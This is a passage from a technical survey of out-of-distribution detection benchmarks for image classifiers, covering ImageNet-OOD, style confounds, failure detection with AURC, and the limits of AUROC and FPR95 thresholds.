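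*COOkeD* (2025), which presents a detector that combines several classifiers, treats it as a general rule that near-OOD sets differ from the ID data only in class, while far-OOD sets also differ in style and are therefore easier to detect. This rule is slightly too simple, since many of the images in NINCO, a near-OOD set, come from iNaturalist rather than ImageNet.

To separate the two effects, researchers need ID images that differ from the training data only in style and outliers that differ only in class. Such outliers are harder to find than the ID images, which three datasets provide. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 sketches covering all 1,000 classes.

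### Building ImageNet-OOD

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, took their outliers from ImageNet-21K, because its images went through the same collection process as those of ImageNet-1K. (They are not the Yang and Zhang behind OpenOOD.) This keeps differences in style small, but many ImageNet-21K classes overlap with ImageNet-1K, so most of the work lay in removing ambiguous classes. They removed:

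- classes above or below an ImageNet-1K class in WordNet, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream
- everything that WordNet lists under "organism", where the tree misses overlaps such as the one between "herbivore" and "cattle"
- classes that a classifier might reasonably treat as variants of a known class
- classes that people can't reliably tell apart by eye, such as viola and violin, or aqualung and scuba diver

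A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, so a cat might count as a variant, an unusual animal. Yang and colleagues used WordNet to find the broadest categories that still separated the ImageNet-1K classes, and excluded anything that fell inside them.

Removing the WordNet relatives and the organisms left 5,074 candidate classes, too many to compare with each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers therefore compared each ImageNet class only with its siblings in the tree, which for "microwave" include "oven" and "coffee maker". This left 13,831 pairs, and they chose 1,000 classes by looking at example images. Further filtering produced the final set of 31,807 images in 637 classes, including resistors, sushi and skyscrapers.

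In the last step, they examined the 1,000 images that most resembled ImageNet's validation images. This was less thorough than inspecting every image, as was done for NINCO, so some images may still contain objects from ImageNet classes. For example, one of the new dataset's classes is "reporter", and a picture of a reporter may well include a microphone, which is an ImageNet class.

### Matched distances and a zoomed ostrich

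If a detector responds mainly to class, it should give a painting of a known class a lower OOD score than a photograph of an unknown class. Yang and colleagues tested this while controlling for each image's distance from the ID data. They measured the distance to the nearest ImageNet image, using features from a ResNet-50 trained without labels on a separate photo collection. They then split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each, grouped by distance, and computed each subset's AUROC against ordinary ImageNet images.

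At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected restyled images of known classes more easily than photographs of new classes. To measure the difference, the researchers fitted a straight line to each dataset:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{distance}$$

For energy, the 95% confidence interval for $\alpha$ ran from 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and from 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The intervals for ViM and ReAct didn't overlap either, but those for MSP did.

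The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The constant $\alpha$ is the predicted AUROC at a distance of zero, so a ten-point gap there may not hold at the distances where most images lie. The matching also depends on the network that measures distance. If its features barely change with colour and texture, a painting will count as close to a photograph even when they look very different to a person.

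A restyled image may also get a low score because the classifier fails to recognise it. Yang and colleagues therefore looked only at correctly classified images. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that each detector rejected when its threshold was set to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD.

| Detector | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0 | 41.9 | 53.6 |
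| Maximum logit | 17.8 | 58.7 | 65.6 |
| Energy | 19.3 | 61.2 | 67.4 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 68.8 | 85.3 |

The four detectors behave similarly on ordinary photographs and differ greatly only on altered images. MSP is the least sensitive to style, but it still rejects more than half of the corrupted images that the classifier labels correctly.

A photograph of an ostrich illustrates the effect. A ResNet-50 classified it correctly with almost 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked it above 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, and MSP still ranked it above 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. However, energy ranked it above only 83.7% of the outliers, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%. The rejection rates above suggest that such drops are frequent, though a single image can't show how common they are.

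### Networks that have learned nothing

The same researchers ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so they argued that a sound detector should perform at chance on any dataset. The detectors performed at chance on ImageNet-OOD, but on the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C, they ranked blurred images as outliers and noisy images as more in-distribution than ordinary photographs. They also tended to rank ImageNet-R images as in-distribution. Untrained versions of two other convolutional networks gave similar results, except for ViM on one of them.

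A likely explanation is that even random filters respond to contrast between neighbouring pixels, which blur reduces and noise increases. A detector can then separate images by sharpness without any information about classes.

This check is weaker evidence of a problem than it first appears. ViM uses the features of training images, so it has some information about what is in-distribution even when the network is random. Training also changes what the features respond to. The trained ResNet-50 gave ImageNet-R images low scores, while the untrained networks tended to give them high ones, so an untrained network's biases don't predict those of a trained one.

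The experiment is more useful as a test of the dataset. If ImageNet-OOD had differed from ImageNet in sharpness or noise, the untrained networks would probably have separated the two. They did not, which is good evidence that the sets match in simple image statistics.

### Nine detectors on 13 networks

In the largest experiment, Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. They compared results on ImageNet-OOD with results on OpenImage-O, whose outliers come from a different source. The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over the networks. Max-Cosine uses only the angle between an image's features and each class's weights, and ASH-B is a version of ASH that sets all the features it keeps to the same value.

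| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD, sketches as ID | ImageNet-OOD, failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 | 86.9 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 41.0 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 39.9 | 83.1 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 38.0 | 84.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 41.8 | 81.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 36.9 | 65.7 |
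| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 30.7 | 65.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 | 26.3 | 55.0 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B leads MSP by 5.5 points and ViM leads it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B falls slightly behind MSP, ViM only equals MSP, and the best detector, Max-Cosine, leads MSP by 0.9 points. In a smaller test on one ResNet-50, the leads of two older methods also shrank: ODIN without its pixel shift and OpenMax each led MSP by 3.4 points on OpenImage-O, but by only 1.2 and 1.0 points on ImageNet-OOD.

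ID contamination can't explain much of this, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found it in only 4.9% of their OpenImage-O sample. Yang and colleagues attribute the lost gains to style. To find the cause, they examined the images where the detectors disagreed most with MSP. ViM tended to flag images that looked like textures, and ASH-B those containing text.

These examples fit the explanation but don't prove it. A page of text is arguably a new subject as well as a new style. The two outlier sets also contain different classes, so harder classes may explain some of the lost lead. A cleaner test would use images of the same new classes in both styles.

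The sketch column gives more direct evidence. ImageNet-Sketch is the ID data there, so a detector has to rank a sketch of a known class above a photograph of an unknown one. Every detector scores below 50%. The nearest-neighbour detector gives the sketch the lower score about three times in four.

The last column reports results for a different task, failure detection, in which a detector should accept only the ID images that the classifier labels correctly and flag both the misclassified ones and the outliers. MSP scores highest in this column and in the paper's four other failure-detection tests, in line with earlier studies.

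This leaves a puzzle. Maximum logit beats MSP by 0.7 points at finding new classes but trails it by 2.8 points at failure detection, although the outliers are identical. The explanation comes from splitting the ID images into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = a \cdot \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\cdot \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}.$$

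In the paper's breakdown, MSP separates correctly classified images from outliers with an AUROC of 86.9%, and maximum logit with 86.3%. For misclassified images, the figures are 54.7% and 61.8%. At an accuracy of about 76%, typical of a ResNet-50, maximum logit loses roughly 0.5 points of overall AUROC on the first group and gains 1.7 on the second, so its whole advantage comes from misclassified ID images. Yang and colleagues also found that the two detectors rank the outliers almost identically.

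Maximum logit lets through more of the classifier's mistakes on known classes, such as a spaniel labeled as a terrier. This helps someone collecting examples of new classes, because the spaniel belongs to a known class, but it hurts someone trying to catch errors.

### Counting restyled images as ID

Full-spectrum evaluation tests whether detectors flag images for a change in style alone. It keeps the usual outliers but adds altered images of known classes to the ID test set, so flagging a blurry photo of a dog counts as an error. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues add 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, all of ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2, a later set of 10,000 photographs collected to mimic the original test data.

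Most detectors scored more than 10 AUROC points lower on the near-OOD test than on the standard test. MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which trains the classifier on a two-level hierarchy of classes, had the smallest drop, from 72.85% to 66.17%. It scored below MSP on the standard test but more than five points above it on the near-OOD test.

These averages understate the problem, because 45,000 of the 95,000 ID images are still ordinary ones. By the same kind of weighted average as above, MSP's result on the altered images alone, $A$, follows from

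$$60.8 = 0.47 \times 76.0 + 0.53 \times A.$$

This gives about 47%, slightly worse than chance and close to the 48.0% that Yang and colleagues measured for MSP with ImageNet-R as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD as the outliers. The same calculation for MOS gives about 60%, so even the most robust detector separates altered images of known classes from new classes rather poorly.

Training on more varied images can improve near-OOD detection. AugMix trains a classifier on randomly distorted mixtures of each photograph. Zhang and colleagues got their best near-OOD result, 69.7%, by combining it with SHE, a detector that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for its predicted class. SHE scored 61.2% after ordinary training. On far-OOD images, it scored about 83% with either kind of training.

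*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that Outlier Exposure, which trains a model with outliers, improved a ResNet-18's detection of new classes on most datasets but made it worse at classifying altered images of known classes. A benchmark with only ordinary ID images would show the improvement in detection but not the decline in classification.

Image style also confounds full-spectrum evaluation. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) objects that this evaluation ignores differences in style between the ID images and the outliers. Many of the ID images are paintings or corrupted pictures while the outliers are unaltered, so the test penalises a detector that reacts to style, whereas a standard test with outliers from another source favours it. The paper instead proposes ImageNet-FS-X,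 which splits the classes of each altered dataset into known and new ones so that both groups appear in the same styles.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, also applied the same changes to images of known and new classes, using 15 kinds of corruption at their highest strength. Existing detectors did worse on the corrupted images, and those that rely on statistics of the training data, such as Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours, fell to an AUROC of about 50%. Yet the two groups could still be separated well by their positions along a line in feature space from the average outlier to the average ID image, which was drawn using the true labels.

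Their own detector estimates this line from the incoming images and updates it as conditions change. It beat the alternatives by at least 9 AUROC points on corrupted ImageNet data and by 5 on clean data. However, each main test mixed ID images with an equal number of outliers from a single collection. The line may therefore capture the identity of that collection, the shortcut Lee and Kang found in detectors fitted to known outliers. Separability along such a line doesn't establish that the features distinguish new classes rather than the collection they came from.

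### Reasons to flag a change of style

Zhang and colleagues count altered images as ID because a person would do the same, and because a system that flags such an image typically withholds its prediction, even when the classifier could have labeled the image correctly.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues instead that a detector should flag a change of style, because it can make a network's output unreliable. OpenOOD's own figures lend this some support. The ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.2% on ordinary images to 54.4% on the full-spectrum set. This implies an accuracy of only about 35% on the altered images, so most of the predictions that a detector would withhold on them are wrong.

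*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) likewise presents a detector intended to catch both new classes and altered images. In one experiment, Liang and colleagues treat ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A (unusually difficult photographs of known classes) as outliers. Their score raised another method's average AUROC from 79.8% to 81.1%, which they count as an improvement. Under the full-spectrum convention, ordinary and altered images are both ID, so a detector should not separate them, and the same rise would count as worse performance. Readers therefore need to know a paper's convention to interpret its results on these datasets.

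Image style is an imprecise guide to which predictions are unreliable. At the threshold described earlier, ViM rejected 69% of the ImageNet-R images that the classifier got right. An app that can ask its user to retake a blurred photograph may tolerate such rejections, but a system that has to keep working through a snowy night may not. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes identifying the type of shift instead of flagging all shifts alike, because different shifts carry different risks and call for different responses. For instance, removing noise may help with a corrupted image, but not with a class the network has never learned.

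### How far the ImageNet-OOD result extends

Yang and colleagues took each detector's settings from its original paper, and those settings may not have suited some of their 13 networks. ReAct may be an example, since it trails MSP by 16 points on ImageNet-OOD but is slightly ahead of MSP in OpenOOD 1.5 on near-OOD images with a ResNet-50. But maximum logit and Max-Cosine have no settings to tune, and energy is normally used at a temperature of 1. These three still led MSP by less on ImageNet-OOD (between 0.1 and 0.9 points) than on OpenImage-O (between 1.2 and 3.3), so poor settings can't account for the general pattern.

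The exclusion of organisms from ImageNet-OOD is a larger gap. Some people and plants remain in the published list of classes, such as "nurse", "referee" and "pumpkin", but there are no animals. ImageNet-OOD therefore provides no evidence about how detectors handle an unfamiliar bird or breed of dog, which is one of the hardest and most natural tests for an ImageNet-1K classifier, since about 400 of its classes are animals.

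A newer dataset controls the image source even more tightly. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, point out that ImageNet-OOD's images come from outside the ImageNet-1K collection and may still differ in style. They looked for outliers inside ImageNet's validation set, starting from 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators judged each image independently, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They accepted an image only if they could name its true class and saw no ImageNet object in it.

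The resulting set has 655 images from 522 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a fish, that was labelled as an electric ray in ImageNet. More than half of the images show a close relative of the class on their original label, such as another breed or a related species. The set is extremely hard and closely matches ImageNet in style, because every image had already passed as a known class when people checked ImageNet's labels.

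On a ResNet-50, the findings agree with those from ImageNet-OOD. MSP had an AUROC of 71.8%, ASH with scaling had 70.4%, and the best of 21 detectors, a version of the relative Mahalanobis distance, had 74.2%. Part of its 2.4-point lead over MSP may be luck, since Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector using the same 655 images that produced these scores.

Liang and colleagues ran a further test with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions that classifies a picture by comparing it with the class names. On ImageNet-OOD, CLIP's equivalent of MSP scored 78.3%, maximum logit 78.7% and energy 76.8%. Their own score, which subtracts the average of the next-highest logits from the highest one, reached 80.3%. This two-point gain over MSP is larger than any in the 2023 experiment but still small.

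The result doesn't extend to every modern network, however. With EVA-02, a large vision transformer, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that MSP scored 74.4% on their dataset and the relative Mahalanobis variant scored 84.2%. All four Mahalanobis variants scored above 83%, so a lucky choice of variant can't explain the lead. A difference in source can't explain it either, because the outliers and the ID images come from the same validation set. On ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, the best detector also beat MSP, by 80.3% to 73.7%, so the difference between networks isn't simply one of convolutional networks versus transformers.

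Both of these networks had seen labelled images from ImageNet-21K, which may include some of the outlier classes. DINOv3, a transformer, instead learned its features from unlabelled images. Rozumnyi and colleagues trained only its final layer on ImageNet-1K, and the best detector still beat MSP by 81.0% to 75.3%. The gain at a fixed threshold was large here too, with the lowest FPR95 at 64.4% compared with 80.2% for MSP. On EVA-02 this gain was smaller, at 65.0% compared with 70.5%. A detector that ranks images much better than MSP on EVA-02 therefore still accepts almost two thirds of the images from new classes.

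## Should a detector be judged on new classes or on the classifier's errors?

Researchers usually justify OOD detection as a way to stop a classifier from giving wrong answers, but most benchmarks test whether a detector finds new classes. The two aims overlap, because a classifier can't label an image of a new class correctly. They differ on images of known classes. Suppose a classifier of dog breeds correctly labels a spaniel in a Halloween costume, but labels an ordinary photograph of another spaniel as a terrier. The table shows what a detector should do with these two images and a picture of a cat under three aims.

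| Image | Find anything unlike the training data | Find new classes | Find the classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costumed spaniel, labelled correctly | Flag | Accept | Accept |
| Ordinary spaniel, labelled as a terrier | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Cat, labelled as a terrier | Flag | Flag | Flag |

A standard benchmark penalises a detector for flagging the ordinary spaniel, although the flag would prevent a wrong answer.

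### The case for judging by errors

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that most researchers state the goal of catching a classifier's failures but then test something else. Errors are also easier to define than outliers. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, and a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is hard to say at which step the images stop being in-distribution, but every prediction is either right or wrong.

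Guérin and colleagues also measured how many of a classifier's errors a perfect OOD detector would prevent. They simulated the detector from the true labels, so it flagged every outlier and no ID image. In 18 tests with new classes, its median recall of wrong predictions was below 93%, so it missed more than 7% of them in at least half the tests. All the missed errors were on known classes.

Errors on known classes would make up a far larger share of the wrong predictions where outliers are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs belong to new classes, and that the classifier gets 5% of the other 9,900 wrong. It then makes 595 wrong predictions, and a perfect OOD detector prevents 100 of them, or 17%.

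The choice of aim also affected comparisons between real detectors. Guérin and colleagues tested six detectors on new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. Outside-the-Box, which flags images whose features fall outside the range seen in training, clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it didn't stand out at catching outliers. It has no threshold to set. The other five each used the threshold that worked best on the test data, so their results show what they could achieve rather than what a user would get.

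### Risk and coverage

AUROC can measure failure detection as the probability that a correct prediction scores higher than a wrong one. This works poorly for methods that change the classifier, because a worse classifier may make additional errors that are easy to detect, which raises the AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues instead recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). For a threshold $\tau$, coverage is the share of images that the detector accepts, and risk is the classifier's error rate on them:

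$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = P\big(S(x) \geq \tau\big), \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = P\big(\hat{y} \neq y \mid S(x) \geq \tau\big)$$

AURC is the average risk as coverage rises from 0 to 1, so lower is better. Suppose a detector ranks five images from highest score to lowest, and the classifier's answers on them are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. As the detector accepts the images in that order, the risk, or error rate among accepted images, is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which averages 0.197. Ranking all three right answers first would lower the average to 0.130, the lowest possible without a better classifier.

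Failure-detection AUROC and AURC can rank the same methods differently. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the probability that a prediction is right, had a better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than MSP averaged over Monte Carlo dropout. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout version had the better AURC on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, its AURC was 0.067, compared with 0.073 for ConfidNet.

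The benchmark, FD-Shifts, includes photographs from wildlife cameras (iWildCam), medical images (CAMELYON-17), house numbers and both CIFAR datasets. It also includes BREEDS, which groups ImageNet classes into broader ones and tests the classifier on subclasses missing from its training data. Other tests add corrupted images or new classes. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for a ViT. Rows aren't comparable because the classifier's accuracy can differ between tests.

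| Test | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, ordinary images | 86.1 | 111 | 188 |
| BREEDS, new subclasses | 105 | 120 | 159 |
| CIFAR-100, new subclasses | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers as new classes | 456 | 452 | 470 |
| House numbers, held-out digits | 147 | 146 | 124 |

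MSP was always the best of these three on images of known classes, often by a wide margin. On new classes, maximum logit was slightly better than MSP in all three tests. Mahalanobis was better in two but worse on CIFAR-100 with house numbers as the new classes. Across the whole study, Jaeger and colleagues found that no published method beat MSP over a realistic range of failures. MSP or its dropout version was best or close to best on every test without new classes.

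There were some exceptions. On one set of medical images, ConfidNet had an AURC of 0.132, compared with 0.143 for MSP, though results on that dataset varied a lot between runs. The study left out several popular OOD detectors, including energy, ViM and ReAct.

MSP may be even stronger than many papers report, because of a rounding error. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, and a very confident network produces many that round to exactly 1. The images with those probabilities tie, so MSP can't rank them against each other. With a ViT on CIFAR-10, MSP's failure-detection AUROC was 94.9% at 64-bit precision and 85.9% at 32-bit. Jaeger and colleagues recommend computing the softmax with 64 bits or dividing the logits by a temperature first.

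### Altered images and the choice of threshold

Judging a detector by the classifier's errors also settles how to treat altered images of known classes, since the detector should accept those the classifier labels correctly and reject the rest. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version from CLIP on the paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R. The ordinary network labelled 36.2% of them correctly and the CLIP network 60.6%. MSP accepted 71.6% of the images with the first network and 92.3% with the second. A benchmark that counts every rendition as an outlier therefore gives the more accurate network the worse score. If it counts them all as ID instead, a detector has to accept the 39% that the CLIP network mislabels.

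Averly and Chao therefore count an image as acceptable only if the classifier labels it correctly. They ran five detectors on several ImageNet classifiers, and MSP was always the best at catching errors on ordinary ID images. It was generally the best on altered images too, but no detector was consistently best on new classes. The failure-detection results on ImageNet-OOD also favoured MSP. This makes sense because ordinary training raises the probability of the correct class but doesn't teach a network about classes it has never seen.

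The same view changes how to set the threshold. The usual rule accepts 95% of all ID images, including those the classifier gets wrong. Misclassified images tend to have low scores, so accepting 95% of only the correctly classified images allows a higher threshold. With a ResNet-50, every detector that Averly and Chao tested then rejected more images of new classes. MSP improved the most and matched the more advanced methods. The higher threshold also rejects more ID images, but the classifier got most of these wrong.

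Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) report a larger reversal on a ResNet-50 in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*. They compared MSP with GradNorm, a detector based on the network's gradients. MSP's FPR95 was 27.5 points worse when all of ImageNet's validation images counted as ID, but 16.6 points better when only the correctly classified images did. Two of the four outlier sets, Places and Textures, contain many ImageNet classes, so the size of these gaps is uncertain. But both comparisons used the same outliers, so the reversal came from the choice of ID images.

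Work on safety monitors has adopted the view that a detector should be judged on the classifier's errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whatever distribution the inputs come from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to vision-based landing, calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

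### When finding new classes is the goal

Some users want to find new classes. Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD, give data collection and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as new data arrives, as examples. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) uses detection for continual learning in arc welding. A biologist searching wildlife photographs for unexpected species would gain little from a detector that mostly flags blurry pictures of common deer, even if the classifier got them all wrong. Jaeger and colleagues also accept the outlier label in anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier with errors to count.

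Error-based tests also have drawbacks. Each classifier makes different errors, so the right answers to the test change with the classifier. Researchers must also decide how many new classes, altered images and ordinary images to include, and a detector's overall score depends on that mix. Jaeger and colleagues partly avoid these problems by reporting results for each kind of image separately. In their new-class tests, they also leave out the ID images that the classifier gets wrong, so flagging those images doesn't affect a detector's score.

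### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that a classifier trained only on known classes need not learn what distinguishes them from everything else, so a better score can't make it a reliable detector of new classes.

Feature-based detectors test whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, but images from a new class can have similar features. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and used dogs as the outliers. The network was not trained to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%.

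To measure this overlap in ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier, which they call the Oracle, on labelled features of both ID images and outliers. They treat its error on new images as a limit that no feature-based detector can beat. This claim is too strong, because a curved boundary might separate images that a linear one can't.

Even when the features do differ, a detector has no information about which differences matter. Li and colleagues looked for the directions in which the features of ID images and outliers varied most, and kept however many worked best for the Mahalanobis detector. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But with a ViT, the directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Similarly, in Lee and Kang's hold-out tests, rules fitted to some outlier sets often did much worse on others.

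Logit-based detectors test whether the classifier's choice among the known classes is uncertain. An ID image can also make that choice uncertain if it shows several objects. When Li and colleagues tested how well such ImageNet photographs could be separated from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 60%. Outliers can also receive confident labels. For example, a small network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks. Across 14 ImageNet networks and three outlier sets, MSP accepted an average of 66.5% of outliers as ID at the usual threshold.

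Their example of the "striped" class in Textures is weaker. Logit-based detectors did no better than chance on it, but many of the stripes belong to zebras, which are an ImageNet class.

### The remedies they tested

Li and colleagues then tried the most common ways to improve detection:

- **Combining features and logits.** Adding the MSP and Mahalanobis scores helped some networks on Textures, but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.
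- **Training with outliers.** Outlier Exposure's gains on most datasets didn't extend to MNIST, which looks very different from the training outliers. Its cost in accuracy on altered images of known classes was more than 10%.
- **Adding an "unknown" class.** A network learned to separate keyboards and porcupines from an extra class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice.
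- **Measuring the model's uncertainty about itself.** Bayesian methods and ensembles compare the predictions of several plausible versions of a network. More ID data makes these versions agree, although it does nothing to make outliers less likely. In a test with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.
- **Using larger networks and more data.** This helped, but even the largest of 12 networks left the Oracle with an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and existing detectors did worse than the Oracle.

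Generative models avoid the classifier altogether by estimating how likely an image is under the ID distribution. Bayes' rule shows what this leaves out:

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})} \cdot \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

A generative model of the ID data gives only $p(x \mid \text{ID})$. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which ID values are normally distributed around 0 and outliers around 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the ID values gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is much more likely to be an outlier. Its AUROC is 85.5%. Treating larger numbers as more likely to be outliers gives 92.1%, but choosing that rule requires knowing which side the outliers are on.

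### Can a flawed proxy still be useful?

These detectors can't be relied on for every possible outlier, but they can still be useful. A detector that accepts 66.5% of outliers rejects the other 33.5%, almost seven times the 5% rate at which it rejects ID images. Networks trained on two or three classes are also extreme cases, since a network needs to learn many more features to separate 1,000 classes. The largest network had an Oracle error of just over 5%, so its features allowed an AUROC of nearly 95%.

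Li and colleagues acknowledge that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection. Some of this evidence is hard to interpret, because several of their strongest networks had trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's outliers. They conclude that researchers should aim to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By the equation above, this estimate requires assumptions about what the outliers look like and how common they are, so no method can make it from ID data alone.

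Balachandran has responded that the argument complements the finding about the leaked memo class. Researchers can fix a leaked class, but the limit that Li and colleagues describe remains on a clean benchmark. Both studies compare ordinary detectors with a classifier that has seen labelled outliers. Either problem could cause a large gap between the detectors and the classifier, so researchers need to rule out a leak before they attribute the gap to the detector.

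### What AUROC and FPR95 hide

With either aim, benchmark results may poorly predict what a user will experience. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of ID images and has an FPR95 of 40%, and that 1% of 10,000 inputs are outliers. It catches 60 of the 100 outliers and raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 ID images. Only 60 of the 555 flagged inputs, or about 11%, are outliers.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of outliers and $F$ is the FPR95, the share of flags that are right is

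$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi(1-F)}{\pi(1-F) + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}.$$

| Share of outliers | Flags that are right, with an FPR95 of 40% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 92% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% |

The detector has the same AUROC and FPR95 in every row. A better detector helps little at this threshold. With 1% outliers, halving the FPR95 to 20% raises the precision to 14%, and even an FPR95 of zero would raise it only to 17%, because the 495 false alarms remain. Someone who expects few outliers may need a threshold that accepts 99% of ID images or more, and FPR95 doesn't show how many outliers the detector would catch at that threshold.

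Some of these false alarms may help a person who wants to prevent errors. If the classifier had mislabelled 200 of the 495 flagged ID images, 260 of the 555 flags, or 47%, would prevent a wrong answer.

Another problem is that some benchmarks effectively use a different threshold for each outlier set. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) that a deployed system needs a single threshold, chosen before the outliers are known. FPR95 meets this requirement when ID images are the positive group, but not under OpenOOD 1.5's convention, where the threshold depends on the outlier set.

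Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two detectors trained on CIFAR-10. They gave each detector one threshold, set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. SNGP replaces a network's final layer with one designed to respond to distance from the training data.

| Outliers | ODIN, AUROC | ODIN, outliers accepted | SNGP, AUROC | SNGP, outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.1% | 4.3% | 97.4% | 14.1% |
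| LSUN | 97.9% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 5.0% |
| SVHN | 89.9% | 50.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% |

ODIN's average AUROC was 95.6%, but it accepted half of the house-number images. With the threshold chosen on CIFAR-100 instead, it accepted only 17.0% of them but flagged 19.6% of in-distribution images.

The paper also proposes a new summary measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), to reward detectors whose results don't depend heavily on the exact threshold. It requires scores between 0 and 1, with high meaning OOD. At each threshold $t$, $\mathrm{FPR}(t)$ is the share of ID images flagged and $\mathrm{FNR}(t)$ the share of outliers missed:

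$$\mathrm{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 \mathrm{FPR}(t)\,dt + \int_0^1 \mathrm{FNR}(t)\,dt\right) = \frac{1 - (\bar{s}_{\text{OOD}} - \bar{s}_{\text{ID}})}{2}$$

The second form follows because the first integral equals the average ID score $\bar{s}_{\text{ID}}$, and the second equals 1 minus the average outlier score $\bar{s}_{\text{OOD}}$. AUTC therefore depends only on the difference between the two averages, and a lower AUTC is better. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has the better AUTC (26.4% against ODIN's 33.6%), although ODIN ranks the images better and misses fewer outliers at the 95% threshold.

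Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling the scores can also change AUTC even when the detector would flag the same images at a matching threshold. Their more useful advice is to set one threshold on ID images or separate validation outliers, keep it for every test set, and report both kinds of error. Jaeger and colleagues similarly suggest that, for some applications, researchers should report the risk at the coverage the application needs.

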